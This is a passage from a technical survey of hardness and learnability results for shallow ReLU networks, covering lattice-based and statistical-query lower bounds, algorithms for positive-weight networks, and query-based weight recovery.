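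The proof follows a standard template, which starts with a public-key cipher whose decryption function belongs to the class of networks in question. Anyone can encrypt random bits with the public key to produce unlimited ciphertexts labelled with the correct bit. A learner that predicts the bit for fresh ciphertexts has therefore broken the cipher, even if its predictor is not a network in the class. But the hard inputs are ciphertexts, and their distribution depends on how the cipher works. Qian (2026), in *Information Loss Is All You Need*, points out that such a result excludes only a learner that succeeds on every input distribution. It does not rule out that learning from uniform or Gaussian inputs is easy.

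### Learners that only measure correlations

Two papers from 2020 kept the Gaussian inputs and instead restricted the learner to correlational statistical queries: *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks Using Gradient Descent*, by Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, and *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, by Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues.

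A statistical-query learner receives approximate averages instead of individual examples. For each query, it chooses a function $\varphi(x,y)$ with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance $\tau$, and receives some number within $\tau$ of the average of $\varphi(x,f(x))$. The tolerance models sampling error, since an average over roughly $1/\tau^2$ examples is about that accurate. A query is correlational if it has the form $\varphi(x,y)=y\,g(x)$, so that it measures only how strongly the label correlates with a function $g$ chosen by the learner.

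Gradient descent on the squared error works this way. If $h_\theta$ is the current predictor with weights $\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h_\theta(x)-f(x))^2\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[h_\theta(x)\nabla_\theta h_\theta(x)\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\nabla_\theta h_\theta(x)\big]$$

The learner can compute the first term on its own because it knows the input distribution. The second term is a list of correlational queries, one for each weight.

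To see how such a learner can fail, suppose that the target is the product of 10 out of 100 Gaussian coordinates and the learner has to find out which 10. There are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ candidates $f_S$, each with variance 1, and no two of them correlate. For any $g$ with mean square at most 1, Bessel's inequality gives

$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}[f_S(x)\,g(x)]^2\le 1$$

So at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates have a correlation larger than $\tau$ with $g$. Zero is a permitted answer for all the others. With $\tau=0.001$, an answer of zero eliminates at most a million candidates, and the learner may need about 17 million queries. The 2020 papers constructed families of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with a similar lack of correlation. If the width grows with $d$, the number of queries grows faster than any polynomial, even when the labels are exact.

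These bounds have an advantage over cryptographic ones because they need no unproven assumption, but they may not hold for a slightly different learner. In the example, the average of $y^2x_i^2$ is 3 if coordinate $i$ is part of the product and 1 if it isn't. A learner can therefore find all ten coordinates with one hundred queries of this kind, truncated to keep them bounded. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, mention Hermite polynomials, a family that includes these products, as a known case where general statistical queries do much better than correlational ones. Cryptographic bounds apply to every efficient algorithm, so switching to another efficient learner would not avoid them.

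Vempala and Wilmes showed in 2019 why it's hard to prove lower bounds against general statistical queries when the labels are exact real numbers. Suppose that any two networks in a finite family almost never give the same output on a random input. A single exact example then identifies the target network. The learner can number the networks and ask for the target's number, one binary digit per query, so 20 queries are enough for a family of a million networks. Computing the answers might take impractically long, but the statistical-query model counts only the queries.

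### Turning bits into Gaussian numbers

Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, proved a hardness result for Gaussian inputs and exact labels that applies to any efficient learner, but for networks with three hidden layers rather than one. They assumed that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator stretches a short random string into a much longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random string, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits. They used this assumption to show that a class of functions on $d$ random bits is hard to learn, and then extended the result to Gaussian inputs.

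To convert an example $(x,y)$ with bits $x$, we draw $d$ positive numbers, each the absolute value of a Gaussian, and give each one a plus sign if the corresponding bit is 1 and a minus sign if it is 0. The resulting vector $z$ has exactly the standard Gaussian distribution, and its signs still encode $x$. So $(z,y)$ is an example of the function $f(\mathrm{sign}(z))$, where $\mathrm{sign}(t)$ is 1 for positive $t$ and 0 otherwise. But a ReLU network can't represent this function, because the function jumps whenever a coordinate crosses zero and ReLU networks are continuous.

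Daniely and Vardi repaired this with two functions of a single coordinate. $N_1(t)$ climbs from 0 to 1 between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ and agrees with the sign everywhere else. $N_2(t)$ serves as a warning that $t$ is too close to zero. It equals 1 for $|t|\le\delta$ and falls to 0 at $|t|=2\delta$. The lifted network is

$$\tilde f(z)=\Big[f(N_1(z))-\sum_{j=1}^d N_2(z_j)\Big]_+$$

Suppose $f$ is the exclusive-or network, $\delta=0.01$, and the example is $x=(1,0)$ with $y=1$. If the random magnitudes are 0.8 and 1.3, then $z=(0.8,-1.3)$, no coordinate triggers a warning, and the label stays at 1. If the second magnitude is instead 0.015, its warning is 0.5 and the label drops to 0.5. If it is 0.005, the warning is 1 and the label is 0. The new label is always $[\,y-\sum_j N_2(z_j)]_+$, which anyone can compute from $y$ and $z$ without knowing $f$. A learner for the lifted networks therefore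 gives a learner for the original Boolean functions.

The functions $N_1$ and $N_2$ use one hidden layer, $f$ adds its own hidden layers, and the outer bracket adds one more. If $f$ has one hidden layer, the network has three in total.

Chen and colleagues saved a layer for functions that depend on the bits only through a whole number $h(x)$ with few possible values. Parity is an example, where $h$ counts the ones in a secret subset of the bits and $f$ is 1 if the count is odd. They replaced the outer bracket with a sum over the possible values $t$ of $h$. Each term multiplies the value of $f$ at $t$ by a gadget that is zero when $h$ differs from $t$ or a coordinate gives a full warning. This gadget needs only one hidden layer, which makes two in all. An exact version would take about $2^d$ units, so they handled only the case where at most $m$ coordinates give full warnings at once, with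 $m$ growing slowly in $d$. That reduces the size to $d^{\Theta(m)}$, which is still slightly more than polynomial, so their cryptographic assumption must also rule out algorithms that take slightly more than polynomial time.

The conversion also works for other symmetric distributions with independent coordinates, as long as the values don't concentrate near single points, whereas the correlational bounds from 2020 use cancellations specific to the Gaussian. But it is hard to see how the conversion could prove hardness for networks with a single hidden layer, because turning Gaussian numbers into bits uses up the first layer and the hard functions aren't linear in the bits. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by applying a periodic wave directly to a Gaussian projection.

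### Rounding in place of noise

Chen and colleagues used parities as the Boolean functions to prove that every statistical-query learner for two-hidden-layer networks needs more than polynomially many queries or an extremely small tolerance. The trick of Vempala and Wilmes does not apply, since any two of these networks agree on a sizeable fraction of inputs. But parities are easy to learn from exact examples, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 about the secret selection, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations once there are slightly more than $d$ of them. The same method learns the lifted networks if the learner first discards the inputs with unsuitable warnings. Chen and colleagues describe the bound from parities as "somewhat unconvincing" for this reason, and give a second proof based on the learning with rounding (LWR) problem.

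In LWR, the secret is a vector $w$ of $n$ whole numbers modulo $q$. The inputs $x$ are random vectors of the same kind. Each label is $w\cdot x$ modulo $q$, scaled by $p/q$ for some smaller $p$, rounded to a whole number and divided by $p$. For example, with $q=16$ and $p=4$, if $w\cdot x$ is 7 modulo 16, scaling gives 1.75, which rounds to 2, so the label is 0.5. The solver has to tell such labels from random ones. Rounding destroys information much as noise would, but the input still determines the label exactly.

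If LWR is hard, one-hidden-layer networks are also hard to learn on uniform Boolean inputs, even with exact labels. Before the reduction modulo $q$, the product $w\cdot x$ is a whole number between 0 and about $q^2n$. The label depends only on that number, so a piecewise linear function of it can reproduce the labels with $O(q^2n)$ ReLUs. If $q$ is a power of two and we write the entries of $x$ in binary, the inputs become uniformly random bits and $w\cdot x$ is a linear function of them. As in the triangle-wave networks, every unit has the same secret direction.

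There is less evidence that LWR is hard than that LWE, the better-known version with noisy labels, is. If $q$ is polynomial in $n$, LWE is as hard as worst-case lattice problems. The best hardness proof that Chen and colleagues could find for LWR covers only a limited number $m$ of examples, because it requires $q$ to be at least a constant times $mBp$, where $B$ bounds the errors in LWE. With $q=2^{20}$, $B=10$ and $p=16$, that allows on the order of 6,500 examples. A learner may use any polynomial number, so the hardness of LWR is a separate conjecture here, though several proposals for quantum-resistant encryption have relied on it.

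Qian claims to remove the limit for a modified problem, in which each label is the sum, modulo $q$, of a block of rounded products. According to the proof, these labels look random for every polynomial number of examples if worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. It follows that two-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn from exact labels when the inputs are uniform on a finite grid. Qian does not claim the same for ordinary LWR, so the Gaussian result above still needs its own conjecture. The construction is also purely asymptotic. For a secret of 100 numbers, the formula gives a modulus with 134 digits. The proof is new and more than 100 pages long, so it would be natural to wait for other experts to check it. An AI system wrote the code for a partial computer formalization of the proof, and Qian checked the formalization's main statement but not its internal argument.

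| Result | Hidden layers | Inputs | Noise | Assumption, or restriction on the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and Sherstov, 2009 | 1 (threshold units) | arbitrary | none | lattice problems |
| Goel and colleagues, 2020 | 1 | Gaussian | none | correlational queries only |
| Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2020 | 1 | Gaussian | none | correlational queries only |
| Daniely and Vardi, 2021 | 3 | Gaussian | none | local pseudorandom generators |
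| Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021 | 1 | Gaussian | small, adversarial | lattice problems, through CLWE |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | 2 | Gaussian | none | statistical queries only |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | 2 | Gaussian | none | LWR |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | 1 | uniform bits | none | LWR |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 1 | Gaussian | small, Gaussian | lattice problems, through CLWE |
| Qian, 2026 | 2 | uniform on a grid | none | lattice problems |

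### How little noise is enough

No hardness result in the table covers all efficient learners for networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and exact labels. Li and colleagues come close. Their main theorem uses inverse-polynomial noise, but they also prove a version for noise with standard deviation $\sigma=2^{-d^{\eta}}$, for any constant $\eta$ between 0 and 1/2. With $\eta=1/3$ and $d=10^6$ inputs, $\sigma$ is $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$.

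The smaller noise requires a stronger assumption and somewhat wider networks, with a width that grows faster than $\sqrt{d^{1+\eta}\log d}$. An efficient weak learner at this noise level would give an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP in dimension $n\approx d^{1-\eta}$, with the factor

$$2^{O\left(n^{\eta/(1-\eta)}\right)}$$

For $\eta=1/3$ the approximation factor is $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$, far more than a polynomial, so the argument has to assume that even this much easier version of GapSVP is hard. At $\eta=1/2$ the exponent becomes $O(n)$, and an algorithm from 1982 already achieves a factor of that size in polynomial time. A learner would then imply nothing new about lattices, so the argument works only for $\eta<1/2$.

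That algorithm is LLL, named after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász. It subtracts whole-number multiples of basis vectors from one another and reorders them until the basis is reasonably short. Song and colleagues used LLL to learn the cosine neuron $y=\cos(2\pi\gamma\,w\cdot x)$ from exact labels. Take $d+1$ examples. Their inputs must be linearly dependent, so we can compute numbers $\lambda_i$, not all zero, with $\sum_i\lambda_ix_i=0$. An exact label determines $\gamma\,w\cdot x_i$ up to a sign and a whole number, which means that

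$$\gamma\,w\cdot x_i=\varepsilon_i\theta_i+K_i,\qquad \theta_i=\frac{\arccos y_i}{2\pi}$$

with an unknown sign $\varepsilon_i=\pm1$ and an unknown whole number $K_i$. Multiplying by $\lambda_i$ and adding up gives

$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,(\lambda_i\theta_i)+\sum_i K_i\,\lambda_i=0$$

This is a relation with small whole-number coefficients among $2(d+1)$ known real numbers, and finding it means finding a short vector in a lattice. LLL may return a vector exponentially longer than the shortest one. But with enough digits of precision, even wrong relations of that length give sums detectably different from zero, so LLL finds the right one. Solving ordinary linear equations then gives $w$. The method fails with noise because noise corrupts the digits that distinguish the true relation from the false ones.

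The same trick should work for the triangle-wave networks that Li and colleagues use. Except on the rare inputs beyond the end of the wave, an exact label $v$ means that $\gamma\,w\cdot x$ is a whole number of quarters plus or minus $\tfrac14-v$, which gives a relation of the same form. If so, these networks are easy to learn without noise, and a hardness proof for exact labels would need different networks.

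The exact-label case still appears to be open in late 2026. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) surveys the lower bounds and lists only correlational ones for one hidden layer with Gaussian inputs and exact labels. It also lists as open the related question of whether networks with arbitrary positive and negative output weights but no biases can be learned efficiently. The triangle wave can't settle that question, because without biases its parallel folds would all coincide and the wave would disappear.

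Li and colleagues doubt that a method requiring exact labels would have much practical value, since real data always contain some noise. Their objection is less obvious when the labels are a network's outputs, which contain only rounding error. But double-precision numbers have 53 binary digits, and the LLL method above would need far more once there are hundreds of inputs.

### How solid is the lattice assumption?

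Li and colleagues note that GapSVP is NP-hard for factors up to $2^{(\log n)^{1-\epsilon}}$, for any constant $\epsilon>0$, unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. These factors are slightly smaller than any fixed power of $n$, and the learning results need larger ones. Aharonov and Regev showed in 2004 that for factors of about $\sqrt n$ and above, both yes and no answers have short checkable proofs. NP-hardness for those factors would therefore imply NP = coNP, which few researchers believe.

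The main evidence is that algorithms have improved little. Li and colleagues describe LLL, with its factor of $2^{O(n)}$, as still the state of the art. Block versions of LLL, which Schnorr introduced in 1987, do slightly better, but in polynomial time they improve the exponent by only about a logarithmic factor. Larger blocks give better factors but take more time. Reaching a factor of $2^{n^{\delta}}$ takes time roughly $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$, and the known algorithms for polynomial factors take exponential time. These running times also limit what the low-noise theorem can establish. For $\eta=1/3$ we have $\delta=1/2$ and $n\approx d^{2/3}$, so the lattice problem can be solved in time roughly $2^{d^{1/3}}$, and the theorem can't exclude learners slower than that.

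Cryptographers also have a strong practical reason to look for attacks. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first standards for quantum-resistant cryptography, and its key-exchange standard, ML-KEM, relies on a version of LWE with extra algebraic structure. Scrutiny of ML-KEM supports the assumption only indirectly, because an attack that exploits the extra structure might not work on general lattices. An efficient learner, in turn, might not break ML-KEM. It would solve GapSVP for some polynomial factor, but if that factor were $n^{20}$, the deployed schemes might well remain secure.

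In April 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, which claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP with a factor of about $n^{4.5}$, by way of LWE. Such an algorithm would have refuted the conjecture behind the theorem of Li and colleagues. Their reduction would still have been correct, but it would no longer have been evidence that learning is hard, since a learner would only have implied an algorithm that already existed. About a week later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in one step, and Chen withdrew the claim. Qian still builds on the quantum hardness of lattice problems in 2026, but the error in Chen's proof gave no reason to think that such an algorithm couldn't exist, and no one had another argument against it.

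If the conjecture turns out to be false, the bounds for statistical queries will still hold, because they don't depend on unproven assumptions. Daniely and Vardi's result won't be affected either, because it doesn't use lattices. But for one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, the only known hardness result left would be the one for correlational methods.

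## When learning becomes easy: restricted weights, chosen queries and visible weights

The hardness results for learning apply to networks with arbitrary weights, when inputs arrive at random and the learner never sees the weights. Learning can become easy if any one of these conditions is relaxed. Efficient learners exist for some restricted sets of weights, and for every one-hidden-layer network if the learner can choose the inputs. If the learner can see the weights of the triangle-wave networks used in the lattice proof, it already has the function it was meant to learn.

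### Output weights that are all positive

One natural restriction allows neither biases nor negative output weights:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\,[\,w_i\cdot x\,]_+,\qquad \beta_i\ge 0$$

We can take every $w_i$ to have length 1, since $\beta_i$ can absorb its length. In 2022, Chen and colleagues still listed as an open problem whether a polynomial-time algorithm could learn this class from random Gaussian inputs.

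In October 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave such an algorithm, in the same paper that surveys the open cases for one hidden layer. With probability at least 2/3, it returns a predictor whose root-mean-square error is at most $\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square value of $f$. The hidden directions $w_i$ can be almost parallel, and there can be far more of them than input coordinates. Earlier algorithms for the same class were all slow in at least one respect:

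| Year | Running time | Grows too fast with |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $\mathrm{poly}(d/\varepsilon)+(k/\varepsilon)^{O(k^2)}$ | width |
| 2020 | $\mathrm{poly}(dk/\varepsilon)+(k/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2 k)}$ | width, though less severely |
| 2025 | $\mathrm{poly}(d,k)\cdot 2^{\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)}$ | accuracy |
| 2026 | $\mathrm{poly}(d,k,1/\varepsilon)$ | nothing |

For 100 units and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the second term in the first row is about $10^{30000}$ if we set the unknown constant in the exponent to 1. In the second row it is about $10^{64}$.

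Zheng (2026) posted essentially the same result slightly earlier, in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*. Diakonikolas and colleagues remark that the two papers share core techniques, some unusual terminology and a few arbitrary constants. The papers therefore should not count as independent confirmations, and both are very recent preprints.

### Moments that cannot cancel

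The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues first removes the linear part of the network. Since $[z]_+=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|$, the average of $y\,x$ over the examples is $g=\tfrac12\sum_i\beta_iw_i$. Subtracting $g\cdot x$ from each label $y$ leaves

$$y-g\cdot x=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^k\beta_i\,|w_i\cdot x|$$

Replacing $w_i$ by $-w_i$ changes nothing here, so the learner only has to find the line through each $w_i$, not which way $w_i$ points along it.

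To find these lines, the learner measures how the labels correlate with polynomials of the input. For any unit vector $v$,

$$\sqrt{2\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,\big((v\cdot x)^2-1\big)\big]=\sum_{i=1}^k\beta_i\,(v\cdot w_i)^2$$

The learner can estimate the left side from examples, and the right side depends on the hidden directions. Up to scaling, $t^2-1$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree 2. The Hermite polynomial of any higher even degree $q$ gives $\sum_i\beta_i(v\cdot w_i)^q$ in the same way. Knowing this sum for every $v$ is equivalent to knowing $\sum_i\beta_i\,w_i^{\otimes q}$, where the tensor power $w_i^{\otimes q}$ is the array of all products of $q$ coordinates of $w_i$.

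An even power is never negative, so the terms of this sum cannot cancel if every $\beta_i$ is positive, but they can if the signs are mixed. For example, a network can have output weight 1 on two perpendicular directions and $-1$ on the two directions halfway between them, at 45 and 135 degrees. For every $v$, the squared cosines of its angles with the two directions have the same sum in each pair, so the degree-2 sum is zero. With more units, the cancellation can extend to higher degrees. If 40 directions lie in one plane, spaced 9 degrees apart, and their output weights alternate between 1 and $-1$, then every such sum below degree 20 vanishes and so does the linear part $g$. No polynomial of degree below 20 has any correlation with this network's output.

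All these measurements are correlational queries, so the algorithm belongs to the restricted class that the 2020 lower bounds cover. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that those bounds rule out extending their method directly to output weights of both signs.

### From a rough direction to an accurate one

Each sum mixes all the hidden directions together. To separate them, the learner picks a random probe vector $u$ and uses it to reduce the array of degree $2p+2$ to a matrix:

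$$Q(u)=\sum_{i=1}^k\beta_i\,(w_i\cdot u)^{2p}\;w_iw_i^{\top}$$

The probe gives each unit a new weight that depends on a high power of the unit's correlation with $u$. Suppose there are 100 units with equal $\beta_i$, and $u$ has correlation 0.2 with $w_1$ and 0.1 with each of the others. At $2p=10$, the first unit's weight is $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times that of any other unit, and about ten times that of the other 99 together. The direction that the matrix stretches most is then close to $w_1$. If some other $w_i$ is almost parallel to $w_1$, it strengthens the signal. A random probe singles out a given unit in this way with at least inverse-polynomial probability, so polynomially many probes are enough to cover all the units that matter.

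However, such high powers make the quantities very small. In the example, $0.2^{10}$ is about one ten-millionth. In general, a random probe has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt k$ with each hidden direction, and the power has to grow with $\log(k/\varepsilon)$, so a straightforward version of the method would need slightly more than polynomially many examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues reduce the error by using complex probes $u=p+iq$, where $p$ and $q$ are independent Gaussian vectors. In a simple case, the sampling error is proportional to the sum of the squares of the probe's coordinates. For a real Gaussian probe with 400 coordinates, the squares are all positive, and the square of their sum averages about 161,000. For a complex probe of the same length, the squares average zero and mostly cancel, so the squared size of their sum averages only 3,200.

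The result is a list of candidate vectors. For every unit whose $\beta_i$ is not negligible, the list contains some vector within about 8 degrees of the line through $w_i$. The learner can improve a guess this close, whereas for the triangle-wave network a guess 8 degrees off gives no usable signal.

To improve a candidate $v$, the learner mostly keeps the examples for which $v\cdot x$ is close to zero. On those inputs, the part of $w_i$ that points along $v$ contributes almost nothing to the label. The labels therefore look like those of another positive sum, whose hidden directions are roughly the parts of the $w_i$ perpendicular to $v$. Applying the same search to this new sum shows which way to turn $v$. The selection is random: the learner accepts an input with probability

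$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\big(\gamma^{-2}-1\big)(v\cdot x)^2\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a small number that the learner chooses (not the frequency of the triangle wave). This retains a fraction $\gamma$ of the examples and leaves the inputs exactly Gaussian, only compressed along $v$, so that rescaling them gives a fresh instance of the original problem.

Each round shrinks the angle by a constant factor. For 100 units and a mean squared error of 0.01, the angle must fall to about 0.001 radians, or 0.06 degrees. If each round halved it, eight rounds would be enough to reach that from 8 degrees.

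But each round also produces many useless candidates. The learner tests a candidate $v$ by estimating $\sum_i\beta_i(v\cdot w_i)^q$ at a high degree $q$. At $q=500$, a unit 2 degrees away from $v$ contributes 74% of its $\beta_i$, while one 8 degrees away contributes less than 1%. Since no term is negative, a low total means that no sizeable unit is nearby, and the learner discards the candidate. It then keeps one candidate from each cluster of near-duplicates, which leaves at most $k$ and stops the list from multiplying in every round.

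Finally, convex regression finds the coefficients for the functions $|v_j\cdot x|$. The predictor is a linear function plus at most $k$ absolute values, so it is about as small as the original network. One of the earlier algorithms returned slightly more than polynomially many ReLUs, so even evaluating its predictor could take too long.

Diakonikolas and colleagues extend the method to labels with independent, mean-zero noise, using resources polynomial in the noise level. This is an important difference from the lattice method, which needs exact labels.

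Zheng also considers labels whose average given $x$ is not a positive sum at all. If the best positive sum of width $k$ has squared distance $A$ from that average, the learner's squared distance is at most

$$C\,k^3\log^{9/2}(2k/\varepsilon)\,A+\varepsilon$$

for some constant $C$. The factor $k^3$ limits the value of this guarantee. Zheng scales the networks so that their mean square is at most 1/2. For 100 units, then, $A$ has to be below about $5\times10^{-7}$ before the bound can improve on that figure, even if we ignore the constant and the logarithm.

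### What the restriction excludes

Zheng notes that every network in this class is convex and nonnegative, but the triangle wave is neither. It equals $-0.25$ at $t=-0.25$ and at $t=0.75$, but $0.25$ halfway between them, whereas a convex function never rises above the straight line between two points of its graph. The wave requires biases, and each of its downward folds requires a negative output weight, so the class would have to allow both to include it.

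The restriction also excludes some very simple functions. A positive sum can compute the exclusive-or of two bits as $[x_1-x_2]_++[x_2-x_1]_+$. But it cannot compute their logical AND. Since $[a+b]_+\le[a]_++[b]_+$, every positive sum without biases satisfies

$$f(1,1)\le f(1,0)+f(0,1)$$

while AND would need 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Few trained networks would meet such a condition unless someone designed them to. The theorem is more useful as a sign of where the difficulty lies, since neither the width nor near-parallel directions make these networks hard to learn.

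Other restrictions allow output weights of both signs. If the weight vectors $w_i$ are linearly independent, the matrices $w_iw_i^{\top}$ are too, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel completely. Diakonikolas and colleagues list several algorithms that use tensor powers to recover the weights themselves in such cases, including one from 2021 that also handles biases. These algorithms take longer as the vectors get closer to being dependent. Independence also requires at least as many inputs as units, and it rules out the triangle-wave network, whose weight vectors are all parallel.

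Learning also becomes easier when the number of units is small and fixed. An algorithm from 2024 learns sums with both signs in time $(dk/\varepsilon)^{O(k)}$, without any condition on the directions. This is polynomial for fixed $k$ but can still be slow. With five units, 100 inputs, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a constant of 1 in the exponent, it takes about $3\times10^{18}$ steps. The lattice proof doesn't rule out such an algorithm, because it needs a width that grows with the dimension.

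### Choosing the inputs

The second way to make learning easier is to let the learner query the network on inputs it chooses. Chen and colleagues proved in 2021 that such a learner can learn every one-hidden-layer ReLU network, including those with biases and with output weights of both signs. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the dimension, the width, the inverse error and bounds on the size of the weights and biases. As before, the error is the mean squared error on Gaussian inputs.

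The method looks for folds along a straight line. As the input moves along $x_0+t\,v$, the output is a piecewise linear function of $t$, and unit $i$ produces a kink where $w_i\cdot(x_0+t\,v)+b_i=0$. A random line crosses the fold of every unit exactly once. At each kink, only one unit switches on or off, so the network's gradient changes by that unit's weight vector times its output weight, up to sign.

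The exclusive-or network from the first section, $[x_1]_++[x_2]_+-2[x_1+x_2-1]_+$, shows how this works. Suppose a learner who doesn't know the formula moves along the line $(t-1,\;t-0.6)$ and stops at four places. At each stop, the learner measures the gradient with three queries, one at the point itself and two more with a single coordinate changed by 0.01.

| $t$ | Input | Output | Gradient | Change from the previous stop |
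|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (−0.7, −0.3) | 0 | (0, 0) | |
| 0.8 | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1.1 | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.6 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1.5 | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.6 | (−1, −1) | (−2, −2) |

The last column lists the weight vectors of the second, first and third units, each multiplied by its output weight. The learner locates the folds by extending the linear pieces until they meet. Between the last two stops, the output is $2t-1.6$ and then $3.6-2t$, and these are equal at $t=1.3$. The third fold passes through the input there, $(0.3,0.7)$, and is perpendicular to $(1,1)$, so it is the line $x_1+x_2=1$. With twelve queries, the learner has found the whole network except the direction in which each unit switches on. That direction affects only a linear term, because $[z]_+=[-z]_++z$, and a final regression can fit that term.

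In this example the stops happened to separate the kinks. Earlier extraction attacks searched for kinks by bisection. They compared the slope at the midpoint of an interval with the slopes at its ends and continued in the half where the slopes differed. Bisection fails for the narrow bump from the first section because the slope is zero at both ends and almost certainly at the midpoint, so the slopes don't show which half contains the bump.

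Chen and colleagues instead divide the line into many short intervals of equal length and measure the gradient at the midpoint of each. They take the differences between all pairs of gradients as candidate weight vectors, then use regression to find a combination that fits the network. This method cannot separate kinks that are too close together, but they prove that two kinks on a random line are very unlikely to be that close unless their units have nearly the same fold. A group of such units behaves almost like a single fold or a linear function, so the learner can replace the group without finding its members.

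For the bump of width 0.001, this replacement is the zero function. The bump is 0.0005 high, so the copy's mean squared error is about $3\times10^{-11}$, which is very small by the theorem's standard. Multiplying the bump by 31,600 would make it about 16 units high, too large to ignore. The learner would then have to find it, which takes on the order of 1,000 queries. This is consistent with the theorem, whose query bound grows with the size of the weights.

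Stronger assumptions about the weights allow stronger results. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) cites a 2019 algorithm for linearly independent weight vectors and a 2023 algorithm that recovers the exact parameters if the weights are in general position, meaning that they avoid certain coincidences. Chen and colleagues allow arbitrary weights, which makes exact recovery in a limited number of queries impossible, as the bump shows.

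A few hundred queries are enough to find the secret direction $w$, up to its sign, in the networks from the lattice proof. In the example with 400 inputs, frequency 40 and 802 units, the wave has slope 1 or $-1$ at nearly every random input, so the gradient of the network there is $40w$ or $-40w$. Querying one such input, then querying again after a tiny change to each of the 400 coordinates separately, reveals this gradient. If the answers contained fresh noise each time, repeating the queries would average it out. So 401 exact queries, or a larger number of noisy ones, solve a problem that, if the lattice assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can solve from noisy random examples.

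### Queries to deeper networks

Queries do not make every network learnable. Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that no efficient learner can learn all ReLU networks of a certain constant depth from queries, even to within a small constant error on Gaussian inputs. The proof assumes either that LWE is hard or that the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds.

It uses pseudorandom functions. Such a function has a secret key, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random values, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. Under either assumption, some pseudorandom functions are simple enough for a ReLU network of constant depth to compute, with the key in its weights. A learner that could predict the outputs on new inputs would therefore distinguish them from random values. The lifted networks of Daniely and Vardi extend the argument from bits to Gaussian inputs. Anyone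 who can query the Boolean function can also answer a query to the lifted network at $z$ by querying the function at the signs of $z$ and subtracting the warning terms.

This leaves a gap between one hidden layer, where queries are enough, and the constant depth in the theorem. Chen and colleagues expect the gap to be hard to close completely, because that seems to require knowing how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function, a longstanding open question in circuit complexity.

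Kinks are also harder to reach in deeper networks. In a network with one hidden layer, moving the input far enough switches any unit with nonzero weights. A unit in a later layer receives only the outputs of earlier layers, which may never change its state. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) examines an attack by Carlini and colleagues that was supposed to recover every parameter of a deep ReLU network with polynomially many queries. In models trained on small images of digits and clothing, some units stayed on for practically every Gaussian input, and switching them off would have taken a number of queries exponential in the depth. Missing these units also caused errors in later layers, even with exact arithmetic. The paper also proposes a modified attack that recovers units despite this problem.

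Positive results for deeper networks again need restrictions. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) gives a query algorithm for networks with several layers whose units compute powers instead of ReLUs and whose output is a convex function of the input. It runs in polynomial time if the degree of the powers and the number of layers are fixed, but its query bound contains the width raised to roughly the square of the number of layers. The algorithm can also return an ordinary ReLU network by replacing each power with a piecewise linear approximation. For an error of $10^{-4}$, this makes the layers about ten times as wide, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

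### Recovering features from a superposition

The search for kinks works only for ReLUs. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, removes this limitation and treats any function of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i(v_i\cdot x)$$

Each unit vector $v_i$ is a feature direction, and each response $\sigma_i$ can be a different, unknown function. Interpretability researchers often assume that features correspond to directions. They call it superposition when a model has more features than dimensions, and many consider this a fundamental obstacle to separating the features.

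Liu's algorithm recovers every feature direction whose response is not close to linear, provided that the responses have bounded slope and no two directions are nearly identical. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the dimension, the number of features, the inverse of the smallest angle between feature directions, and the other parameters. The algorithm still works if the answers contain small errors, even adversarial ones. It can't recover directions with linear responses, because those responses add up to a single linear function that many different sets of directions could produce.

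The algorithm uses the Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves. A function of $v_i\cdot x$ alone is a combination of waves that all travel along $v_i$, so its transform is zero except on the line through the origin in that direction. The transform of the whole sum is zero except on $n$ such lines. Since $f$ may not have a well-defined transform, Liu first multiplies it by a very wide bell curve, which thickens the lines into narrow tubes. The algorithm then estimates how much of the transform lies in each large slice of space, discards the slices with almost nothing in them and divides the rest further. Goldreich and Levin's algorithm finds the large Fourier coefficients of Boolean functions in a similar way.

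This method suits the triangle-wave network particularly well. All 802 of its units depend on the same projection $w\cdot x$, so together they form one feature with a zigzag response, and the condition on angles holds trivially.

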